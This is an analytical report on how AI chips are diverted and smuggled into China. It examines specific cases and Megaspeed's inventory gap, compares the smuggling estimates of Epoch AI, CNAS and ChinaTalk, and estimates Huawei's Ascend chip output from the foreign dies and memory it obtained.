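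Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. On 30 November it announced that it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post, it was a sample unit. Smaller deliveries to the same customer followed. NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) adds that the customer is not among the seven companies that the United States had blacklisted a week earlier. If Gigabyte's account is right, the first sale was lawful and the rack left its authorised destination afterwards. But Gigabyte has an interest in showing that it followed the rules, and outsiders can't check its account while the customer remains unnamed.

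How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unknown. Gigabyte says it doesn't know either, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The customer might have sent it to China, or sold it to someone in Malaysia who did, perhaps without the customer's knowledge. The "storage chassis" shipment can't have contained the rack, because that flight was months before Gigabyte delivered it.

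Shipping records might still reveal smuggled racks of AI servers. A rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg, so an analyst could search Malaysian export records from late 2025 onwards for heavy consignments with implausible descriptions sent to Chinese companies. A smuggler could defeat that search by taking the rack apart and sending the pieces separately. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian chip buyers and their customer-check records. That disclosure would help investigators more than another database search.

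The evidence about who used the rack is weaker still, because the filings Bloomberg describes don't identify its users or what they computed. Shanghai Shuoyao describes itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers and calls the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024 Megaspeed used an image of the Yangtze River Delta Project when describing its largest data centre to investors, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

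Plans for the project suggest that its developers wanted many more foreign chips. They intended the site to hold up to 800,000 servers, and Chinese chips would have great difficulty providing the planned computing power with the electricity available. However, the plans are evidence only of what the developers intended, and the pledged machines are a tiny fraction of what the site would require.

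### The Dell servers and other partial traces

Serial numbers also link a Singapore company, Aperia Cloud Services, to a buyer in Shanghai. Aperia, then an official Nvidia cloud partner, bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips, and the servers reportedly ended up with Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. According to Business Today, Bloomberg found the servers in Chinese filings and checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale to Aperia. At eight chips per server, the order would have contained 176 chips.

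If the source is reliable, the match shows that Dell sold these particular machines to Aperia and that a Chinese company later had them. It doesn't show who moved them. The H800 was legal to send to China until October 2023, so sending the servers there after that required a US licence.

Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of "unauthorized diversion concerns". That month Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive on charges of defrauding server suppliers. The executive has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

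Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so its prosecutors have concentrated on what buyers told suppliers. In its server-fraud cases, they allege that buyers falsely claimed Singapore companies would be the end users. A conviction would establish that a buyer lied about the end user, but the court might not need to decide where the servers went. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Singapore was investigating whether Dell and Super Micro servers sent to Malaysia contained chips barred from China.

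The table sets out the evidence for four groups of hardware connected with Chinese buyers.

| Hardware | Evidence that it reached China | Maker | First buyer | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 NVL72 rack | Loan filing with a serial number | Gigabyte, which confirmed the sale | An unnamed Malaysian customer, according to Gigabyte | Unknown |
| 22 servers with H800 chips | Chinese filings with serial numbers | Dell | Aperia, according to a person familiar with the sale | Unknown |
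| 32 servers with H200 chips | Filing by Shanghai Kezhan, without serial numbers | Gigabyte, judging by the model name | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Storage chassis", probably servers | Customs record naming Shanghai Kezhan as consignee | Unknown | Unknown | By air from Malaysia |

The 32 servers might have been among the roughly 42 units in the "storage chassis" shipment, since Shanghai Kezhan appears in both records. The prices are compatible, but without serial numbers an analyst can't tell whether these are the same machines.

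### Megaspeed's imports and its inventory

Analysts can apply the nuclear inspectors' material balance to a single company, comparing the stock it should have with what inspectors find:

expected stock = opening stock + imports − resales, returns and other removals

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, about 50,000 more than the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued, according to Epoch AI. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* values the imports at $4.6 billion or more and attributes the figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed imported more processors than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. At roughly one kilowatt each, 136,000 processors would need at least 136 megawatts.

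The missing 50,000 chips could have several innocent explanations. One batch had arrived only about a month before the figures became public, so some may not have been installed. This is a weak explanation for most of the Blackwell chips, which had arrived more than six months before the figures became public. Megaspeed may also have resold chips lawfully within Southeast Asia or returned faulty ones. If it moved chips from Malaysia to its Indonesian subsidiary, both countries would have recorded the same chips as imports. According to MEXC, an Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

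The published counts are also hard to reconcile. More than half of the imported processors were Blackwell chips, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited the data centres. Even if every older chip had been there, the total would have fallen well short of 86,000. The 86,000 figure must therefore include warehouses or later visits, or use a different unit. If the unit is different, an analyst can't subtract the figure directly from 136,000.

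Given these doubts, the gap justifies a full inventory but is only moderate evidence of diversion. A useful inventory would list serial numbers, which investigators could match against suppliers' sales records to identify missing chips. A count alone could miss the replacement of one chip by another. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that a US law firm would make a comprehensive inventory of its processors, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Megaspeed is paying for the work, so independent access to the results would matter.

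The technology publication The Information has made a much larger allegation, that a network of companies moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, and has linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not verify this. The allegation covers H100, H200 and some A100 chips, but Megaspeed accounts for fewer than 68,000 processors of those older generations in the customs records. Most of the 240,000 would therefore have had to come through other importers or in shipments missing from the records.

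Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has cooperated with US inspections. Singapore and the US are still investigating the company. Singapore's investigation has included possible false declarations in Megaspeed's server purchases. Singaporean authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime, although they suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role.

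The US Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Yet ImportGenius records show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Some of those deliveries may have fulfilled earlier orders. An analyst who counted only Nvidia's direct sales would have missed hardware that reached Megaspeed through server makers.

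On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* gives the official reason as a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. That wording covers what they might do as well as what they may have done already. The notice did not identify the chips or their intended recipients, so the listing adds little public evidence about the 50,000 missing chips.

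### Aivres and a large flow with no established breach

Shipment records can document billions of dollars in trade without revealing a violation. Aivres Systems, a server maker in California, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion worth of computers containing Blackwell chips. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that the records do not establish any illegal transfer of restricted processors to China.

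The exports were more than 400 times as valuable as C4ADS's 50 shipments. Their size alone is weak evidence of diversion, because large cloud companies in the region were openly buying servers. Reported recipients included Megaspeed and another Malaysian company, Aolani, which provide cloud services to the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance. Some servers may appear in both Aivres's exports and Megaspeed's imports, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

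Aivres, formerly called Inspur Systems, warrants closer checks because of its ownership. It is an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, which is part of the Inspur group. The United States blacklisted Inspur Group and some of its associated companies in March 2023, but not Aivres. Aivres's Chinese parent might make it easier for Chinese customers to arrange purchases, but ownership is not evidence that Aivres broke a rule.

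One sale shows why tracing servers may not be enough. Aivres sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Indosat had lined up the Shanghai company INF Tech as a client, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. PC Gamer says that the servers went to China, but also that export-control lawyers considered the arrangement lawful. The lawyers' view is much more consistent with INF Tech renting the servers in Indonesia than with an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to China. INF Tech says that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

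The lawyers gave that opinion before BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access. Under BIS's disputed reading of its older rules, investigators would need rental contracts as well as shipping records to tell whether a sale like Indosat's was lawful, even if every rack stayed in Indonesia.

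## Estimating the total from the cases that come to light

Prosecutors and journalists have found some of the AI chips that smugglers moved into China. To estimate a national total, an analyst also has to estimate how many they missed. Epoch AI made the most detailed public attempt in its April 2026 report. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China at the time, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half.

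The report combines two models. The diversion model starts from chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains outside China, and the resale model starts from dealers who sell restricted chips inside the country. Nearly every smuggled chip should be both diverted and resold, so the two models should give roughly the same total if both are accurate.

### Twelve alleged diversions

Epoch AI lists 12 diversion cases, drawn from indictments, a plea deal and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for half of the H100e total, and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing processors, for another 39 per cent. The other ten cases total about 30,000 H100e, and the smallest involves six chips. The national estimate therefore depends heavily on how much hardware from Super Micro and Megaspeed reached China.

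US prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that had no room to store or use them all, and that brokers sent most of the servers on to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, the defendants also allegedly showed auditors substitute servers with identification labels taken from the real ones. If so, an inspector who checked only the labels would have counted servers that had already left.

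The case is still before the courts. Prosecutors have put a specific value on only some of the servers that reached China, $510 million for April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's ratio of 141,000 H100e to $2.5 billion, that is about 29,000 H100e. The model instead uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, or about 71,000 to 141,000 H100e, because prosecutors also claim that most of the servers went to China. This is a reasonable reading of the indictment, but even the bottom of the range is more than twice the $510 million that prosecutors have specified.

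The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker, so the share of its 50,000 missing processors that reached China ranges from none to all in the model. Epoch AI then reduces the figures for all the cases to allow for exaggeration or error, assuming about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate. The list already leaves out attempts known to have failed.

At the midpoints of these ranges, Super Micro accounts for about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed for 55,000 and the other cases for 30,000, or 191,000 together. Discounting this to 80 per cent leaves about 153,000, which is 54 per cent of the alleged total. The share is similar in a later case in Taiwan, where prosecutors say that 74 of the 130 servers in an alleged smuggling scheme, or 57 per cent, reached China. Half is therefore a fair round figure for the share of alleged chips that arrived, although it could easily be wrong for Megaspeed.

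### Dividing by the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all diverted chips that ever comes to public notice. A simplified version of the diversion model is:

total smuggled = alleged chips × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

If half of the 282,000 H100e alleged in the known cases reached China, those cases account for 141,000 smuggled H100e. If they make up a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000 H100e. The table shows how the total changes with both assumptions.

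| Detection rate | If a quarter arrived | If half arrived | If three-quarters arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88,000 | 176,000 | 264,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 | 564,000 | 846,000 |
| 10% | 705,000 | 1.4 million | 2.1 million |

The estimated total depends more on the detection rate, which can change it by a factor of eight, than on the share that arrived, which can change it by a factor of three. Epoch AI seems too confident in considering it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, because the 90 per cent interval from its own diversion model starts at 180,000. If that model's results follow a typical skewed distribution, they imply roughly a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

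Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent and a median of 25 per cent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent and a median of 24.5 per cent. The published results fit the wider range better. A rough reconstruction of the diversion model, using a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve for quantities that vary by multiples), gives these results:

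| | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with 10–80% detection | 540,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Reconstruction with 10–60% detection | 620,000 | 230,000 to 1.7 million |
| Published by Epoch AI | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |

The model therefore probably uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a lognormal distribution with that range would have a median of about 28 per cent, not 25.

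### Where the detection rate comes from

Neither range comes from data on chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. The Super Micro indictment, which covers a long series of shipments, supports that argument.

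The comparison is still weak. A tax authority can estimate how much evasion it misses by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, but nobody has inspected a random sample of the world's AI servers. US investigators also have to follow chips through countries that do not enforce US export rules. Detection can also depend on luck, as when the Taiwanese authorities came across their case during a drug-smuggling investigation.

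The rate also has to be measured in chips, not cases. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's alleged total, so the most important unknown is whether other schemes of that size remain hidden. If large schemes are much easier to find than small ones, investigators may have found well over a quarter of the chips while missing most of the smugglers. But some large schemes may be under investigations that the public doesn't know about. US officials put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors announced the charges.

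A fixed detection rate also makes the total too sensitive to news. At 25 per cent, each additional chip known to have reached China adds four to the estimate, even though that chip was already there. The Information's unverified allegation concerns 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s. If half of them reached China, an analyst who kept the rate at 25 per cent would add up to 480,000 H100e to the total. But such a large discovery would also be a reason to think that investigators find more than 25 per cent of the chips, and a higher rate would offset part of the increase.

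Analysts could use serial numbers to better estimate the share of smuggled servers that come to light. Suppose prosecutors list 1,000 diverted servers, and researchers separately find 200 smuggled servers in Chinese loan filings. If 50 of those 200 are on the prosecutors' list, the prosecutors have found about a quarter of all smuggled servers, and the total is about 4,000. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method works only if the two searches are independent, but careless smugglers may be more likely to appear in both records.

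### Counting sellers

The resale model borrows heavily from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In simplified form, the calculation is:

total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through dealers

The estimated number of sellers comes from news reports. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and its reporters had contact with 25 of them. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, following CNAS. For 2025 it widens the range to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports that year gave a number.

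Sales per seller are much less certain. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI's range is 204 to 12,000 chips per seller each year. If both ranges are again assumed to be lognormal, their medians are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which gives about 117,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so the total would be about 143,000.

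However, a few very large dealers would raise the average well above the median. On the same assumptions, sellers would average about 2,700 chips each, for a total of about 247,000. The estimate therefore depends on how the model represents differences between sellers. Giving every seller the same randomly chosen volume would make the range of results too wide, because all of them would be large or small together. Choosing each seller's volume independently would make the range too narrow, because large and small sellers would mostly cancel out. Epoch AI uses an approach between these two, varying both the size of the whole market and the volumes of individual sellers.

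The best evidence for 2025 is a *Financial Times* investigation, summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper estimated that China received more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI therefore allows for much larger sellers in that period, with sales of up to 40,000 chips a year.

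It converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100e. At that pace, smugglers would have moved about 176,000 H100e in all of 2025, far less than Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000. The two figures are compatible because the newspaper's was a minimum, but if both are right, the journalists must have missed most of the smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate.

Counting sellers can also inflate the total, because a chip that passes through two dealers may be counted twice and some advertised stock may not exist. In a CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces in December 2024, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

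### Why the combined median is so high

The diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100e, and the resale model has a median of 700,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities, but the combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the resale model's. It is this high because Epoch AI averages random results from both models. Both include a small chance of extremely large totals, which raise an average more than small totals can lower it.

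Suppose, for example, that two models each give equal chances to totals of 200,000, 500,000 and 1.2 million. Taking one result from each model produces nine equally likely pairs, whose averages, in thousands, are 200, 350, 350, 500, 700, 700, 850, 850 and 1,200. The median of these averages is 700,000, although each model's own median is 500,000.

Extreme results also become rarer, since in this example both models have to produce 200,000 for the average to be that low. Epoch AI's combined interval therefore starts at 290,000 H100e, while the intervals for the diversion and resale models start at 180,000 and 230,000. This extra confidence is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent.

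The two models probably aren't fully independent. Some cases appear in both, and the *Financial Times* found that Super Micro servers were popular on the Chinese black market in the same months as the $510 million of shipments in the indictment. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell how many of the black-market servers came from those shipments. It averages the two models instead of adding them, so the overlap doesn't cause double counting. But a mistake about those servers could push both models in the same direction, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

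Epoch AI could instead have drawn each result from only one of the two models. If it had given the diversion model at least half the weight, the median would have been between 530,000 and about 610,000 H100e, and the interval would have been nearly as wide as the separate models' intervals. The choice of method therefore accounts for at least 50,000 of the 660,000 H100e.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots directly from server makers and send part of each to China. The quantities come mostly from press reports, so the model, like Epoch AI's, extrapolates from known cases.

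ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, extends the estimate to 2025. It adds the median of a simulation for that year, 312,000 H100e, to the 140,000 chips from CNAS, for a total of 452,000. News of the Super Micro indictment had just raised the 2025 median by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Total through 2025, H100e |
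|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The figures for 2024 differ partly because of different assumptions about the mix of chips. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, an older chip worth roughly a third of an H100, so Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more of the powerful Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. Their chip counts for that year are closer, at 280,000 and 216,000.

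ChinaTalk's interval for the total is probably too wide. Its lower end matches the sum of the two years' low ends (17,500 and 176,000), and its upper end matches the sum of their high ends (780,000 and 565,000). Adding the ends this way would be right only if an extreme result in 2024 always came with an equally extreme one in the same direction in 2025.

The agreement between the three is weak confirmation because they share so much evidence. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and uses a similar method to simulate 2025. Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their usual sales, and Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both rely on the Super Micro indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation. If CNAS overestimated what a typical seller sells, Epoch AI's resale model repeats the error. Epoch AI's diversion model depends less on CNAS, but it relies on the borrowed detection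 rate.

Other published figures derive from the CNAS estimate. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assumed 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, or 4 per cent of the chips that US companies planned to make. According to Expansión, this assumption follows from the CNAS estimate, so it is not a separate measurement.

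ChinaTalk provides one check based on different evidence. A second author estimated China's total computing power from what its companies need to train and run their models, and the two authors worked separately until both had finished. Each arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, including machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. The agreement supports the total but is little evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because ChinaTalk's interval for the total runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. The smuggled amount could be a few hundred thousand higher or lower and the two estimates would still agree.

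### Lower and higher claims

Nvidia disputes that diversion is significant. In 2025 it told the *Financial Times* it had no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department contradicted similar claims by Jensen Huang. By 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

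The two claims conflict less than they appear to. The same spokesperson said that tens of millions of Nvidia processors were in service in approved countries. If the total were 30 million, half of one per cent would be 150,000 chips, close to the 157,000 in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Nvidia's percentage covers only cases that have reached the courts, so it excludes undetected smuggling. A small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales can also be large relative to China's stock of chips.

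The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate in November 2026, when it claimed that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China, not counting China-specific chips such as the H20. Tom's Hardware calculates that this could be 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. That is between 2.1 million and about 3.8 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

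The two estimates may be closer than that. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for the rest of the servers and their cooling, it would represent about 1.5 million H100e, at roughly one kilowatt each. SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026. Its model tracks chips from production to destination, so it could be a more independent check than CNAS or ChinaTalk. But SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips or the split between generations, so outsiders can't test the result.

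A widely shared estimate that about two million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 looks like a mistake. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes the figure to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's April report gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper limit of about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which lists its work up to November 2026, shows no later estimate of the total. Analysts shouldn't use the two million figure unless Epoch AI confirms it.

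People in the industry give a rougher impression of scale. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that insiders consider these far short of the country's training needs. This fits a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e better than one in the low thousands, but is too imprecise to separate 300,000 from a million.

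### Comparison with the customs gap

The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade offers another test, because it comes from customs data rather than known cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published in September 2026, analyses this gap. Its author, Juniewicz, also wrote Epoch AI's April report, which used different data. If the servers contained the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, the gap would represent roughly 180,000 H100e, or 27 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

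The two results are consistent, since the rest could have arrived by other routes. But a total of 300,000 or 1.5 million would also be consistent, so the agreement does little to confirm the median.

The gap could help to rule out the highest detection rates. If investigators found 80 per cent of the trade and half the alleged chips arrived, the simplified calculation gives a total of 176,000 H100e. Almost every smuggled chip would then have had to come from Malaysia and appear correctly in China's import records. That is unlikely, since C4ADS also traced shipments through Vietnam and India, and the smugglers in the Taiwanese case allegedly declared Japan as the destination. If the gap consists mostly of restricted servers, it is moderate evidence that investigators have found much less than 80 per cent of the trade. If it comes mainly from lawful H20 servers or differences in customs codes,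 analysts can infer nothing from it about the detection rate.

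## Estimating domestic chip production from imported parts

Chinese companies also make AI accelerators, and a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese buyer never passes through customs. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put the total from Chinese makers at about 904,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), almost a third of the computing power it thought Chinese companies could use. Trade records still provide some evidence of this production because the factories have relied on foreign parts and machines. Analysts have worked out fairly well which part limits output, but they are much less certain how many chips are made. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 300,000 to 1.5 million chips.

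Most of the research focuses on Huawei because its Ascend chips account for 78 per cent of the computing power in ChinaTalk's domestic total. The nine other makers in that total sold almost as many chips as Huawei, about 1.2 million, but most were far less powerful.

### The bottleneck formula

To make an accelerator, a packaging plant joins logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A shortage of dies, memory or packaging capacity limits production, so analysts can use the same procedure as for centrifuge parts:

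output ≤ y × the smallest of (D ÷ d), (M ÷ m) and P

Here D is the number of usable dies, and d is the number of dies in each chip. M is the number of usable memory stacks, and m is the number of stacks in each chip. P is the number of chips that packaging plants can assemble, and y is the packaging yield, the share of assembled chips that work.

Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. According to Epoch AI, it has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 GB of memory. The memory stacks that China stockpiled hold 16 GB each, so a 910C needs eight. The older 910B has one die and half as much memory. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 per cent and sets no separate limit on packaging capacity. If packaging is the tighter limit, the results are still upper bounds.

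### Dies from TSMC, memory from Samsung

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the foundry TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through a front company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei, and TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

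The figures of $500 million and 2.9 million dies are compatible. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, so each wafer would have to produce 58 good dies. About 80 dies of this size fit on a standard wafer, so the implied yield is 73 per cent, which is plausible for TSMC.

A US rule of November 2026 should make this route harder to repeat. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if it has not approved the chip's designer. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

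Most of Huawei's foreign memory came from open purchases made just before a US export-control deadline. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly, and that China obtained 13 million from all sources. At $15 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's assumed price for smuggled memory, the 7 million stacks would be worth about $1.7 billion. An analyst could look for a surge of that size in South Korea's exports, but HBM shares HS code 8542.32 with ordinary memory chips.

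The table applies the formula only to these foreign parts. It uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80 per cent of the memory went to Huawei.

| | Logic dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained by China | 2.9 million | 13 million |
| Available to Huawei | 2.9 million | 10.4 million |
| Needed per 910C | 2 | 8 |
| Chips it could assemble | 1.45 million | 1.3 million |
| Working chips at 80% packaging yield | 1.16 million | 1.04 million |

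Memory is the tighter limit, so Huawei could have made at most about 1.04 million 910Cs from the foreign parts. Patel and colleagues give a much higher figure of 1.6 million, which is roughly all 13 million memory stacks divided by eight per chip, with no packaging losses and every stack going to Huawei. The two limits are close, and if Huawei had obtained more than about 89 per cent of the memory, it would have run out of TSMC dies first.

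Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used 7.6 million stacks of the memory, including packaging losses, to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make another 280,000 910Cs. These figures assume a packaging yield of 80 per cent. At 70 per cent, Huawei would have wasted more memory already and would waste more in future, so the remainder would make only about 150,000 chips.

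### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to the 280,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved some of its stockpile. To estimate how much memory was smuggled, it looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that have allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It treated their revenue above a normal level as smuggling income and divided it by $15 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the assumed price. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites people familiar with the trade who say that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean they sold a third as much memory. Their extra revenue might also have come from lawful sales.

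Customs records may not identify the memory. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes intermediaries that ship HBM inside partly assembled modules, which do not count as finished AI chips. Companies in China then remove the memory and mount it on domestic chips. An analyst searching for memory imports would miss these shipments.

### Dies from SMIC, memory from CXMT

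China's leading foundry, SMIC, can now make Ascend dies in large numbers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If a tenth of those wafers carried 910C dies and only 30 per cent of the dies worked, SMIC would still make about 1.3 million good dies a year, enough for roughly 650,000 chips before packaging losses. It could raise that number by giving Ascend more of its capacity, which is why most analysts consider memory the main constraint.

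The main Chinese supplier of HBM is CXMT, which mostly makes ordinary computer memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM. Ordinary memory was more profitable and gave more than three times as much capacity per wafer. They expected CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, with a combined yield of only about 25 per cent, because about 35 per cent of the memory dies would work and 70 per cent of the output would survive stacking.

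Timing matters as much as yield. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make 360,000 in 2026, but it would reach that rate only in December. Epoch AI also assumes a memory wafer takes five months to end up in a finished Ascend. If CXMT increased its output evenly during the year, at most about 110,000 wafers would be ready in time for chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI found that its two timing adjustments together cut its estimate to a quarter. They leave enough memory for about 240,000 units of the 950DT, a newer Ascend that uses four larger stacks.

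Even 240,000 now looks too high. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT's orders for HBM3 materials and parts were still only large enough for samples. In October, Reuters reported that CXMT was about to begin limited production of HBM3E, a faster type, with yields of 20 to 30 per cent. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. With a five-month delay, most memory from a production line started in the autumn would reach Huawei's customers in 2027.

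### Why the 2026 estimates differ

| Estimate | Ascend output in 2026 | Memory included |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg in 2025 | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all models | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and other memory |

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays Bloomberg figures that are easy to misread because they mix chips and dies. Of the 1.6 million dies planned, 1.2 million would go into 600,000 910C chips, at two dies each, leaving 400,000 for other models. An analyst who mistook the dies for chips would overestimate planned chip output by roughly a factor of two.

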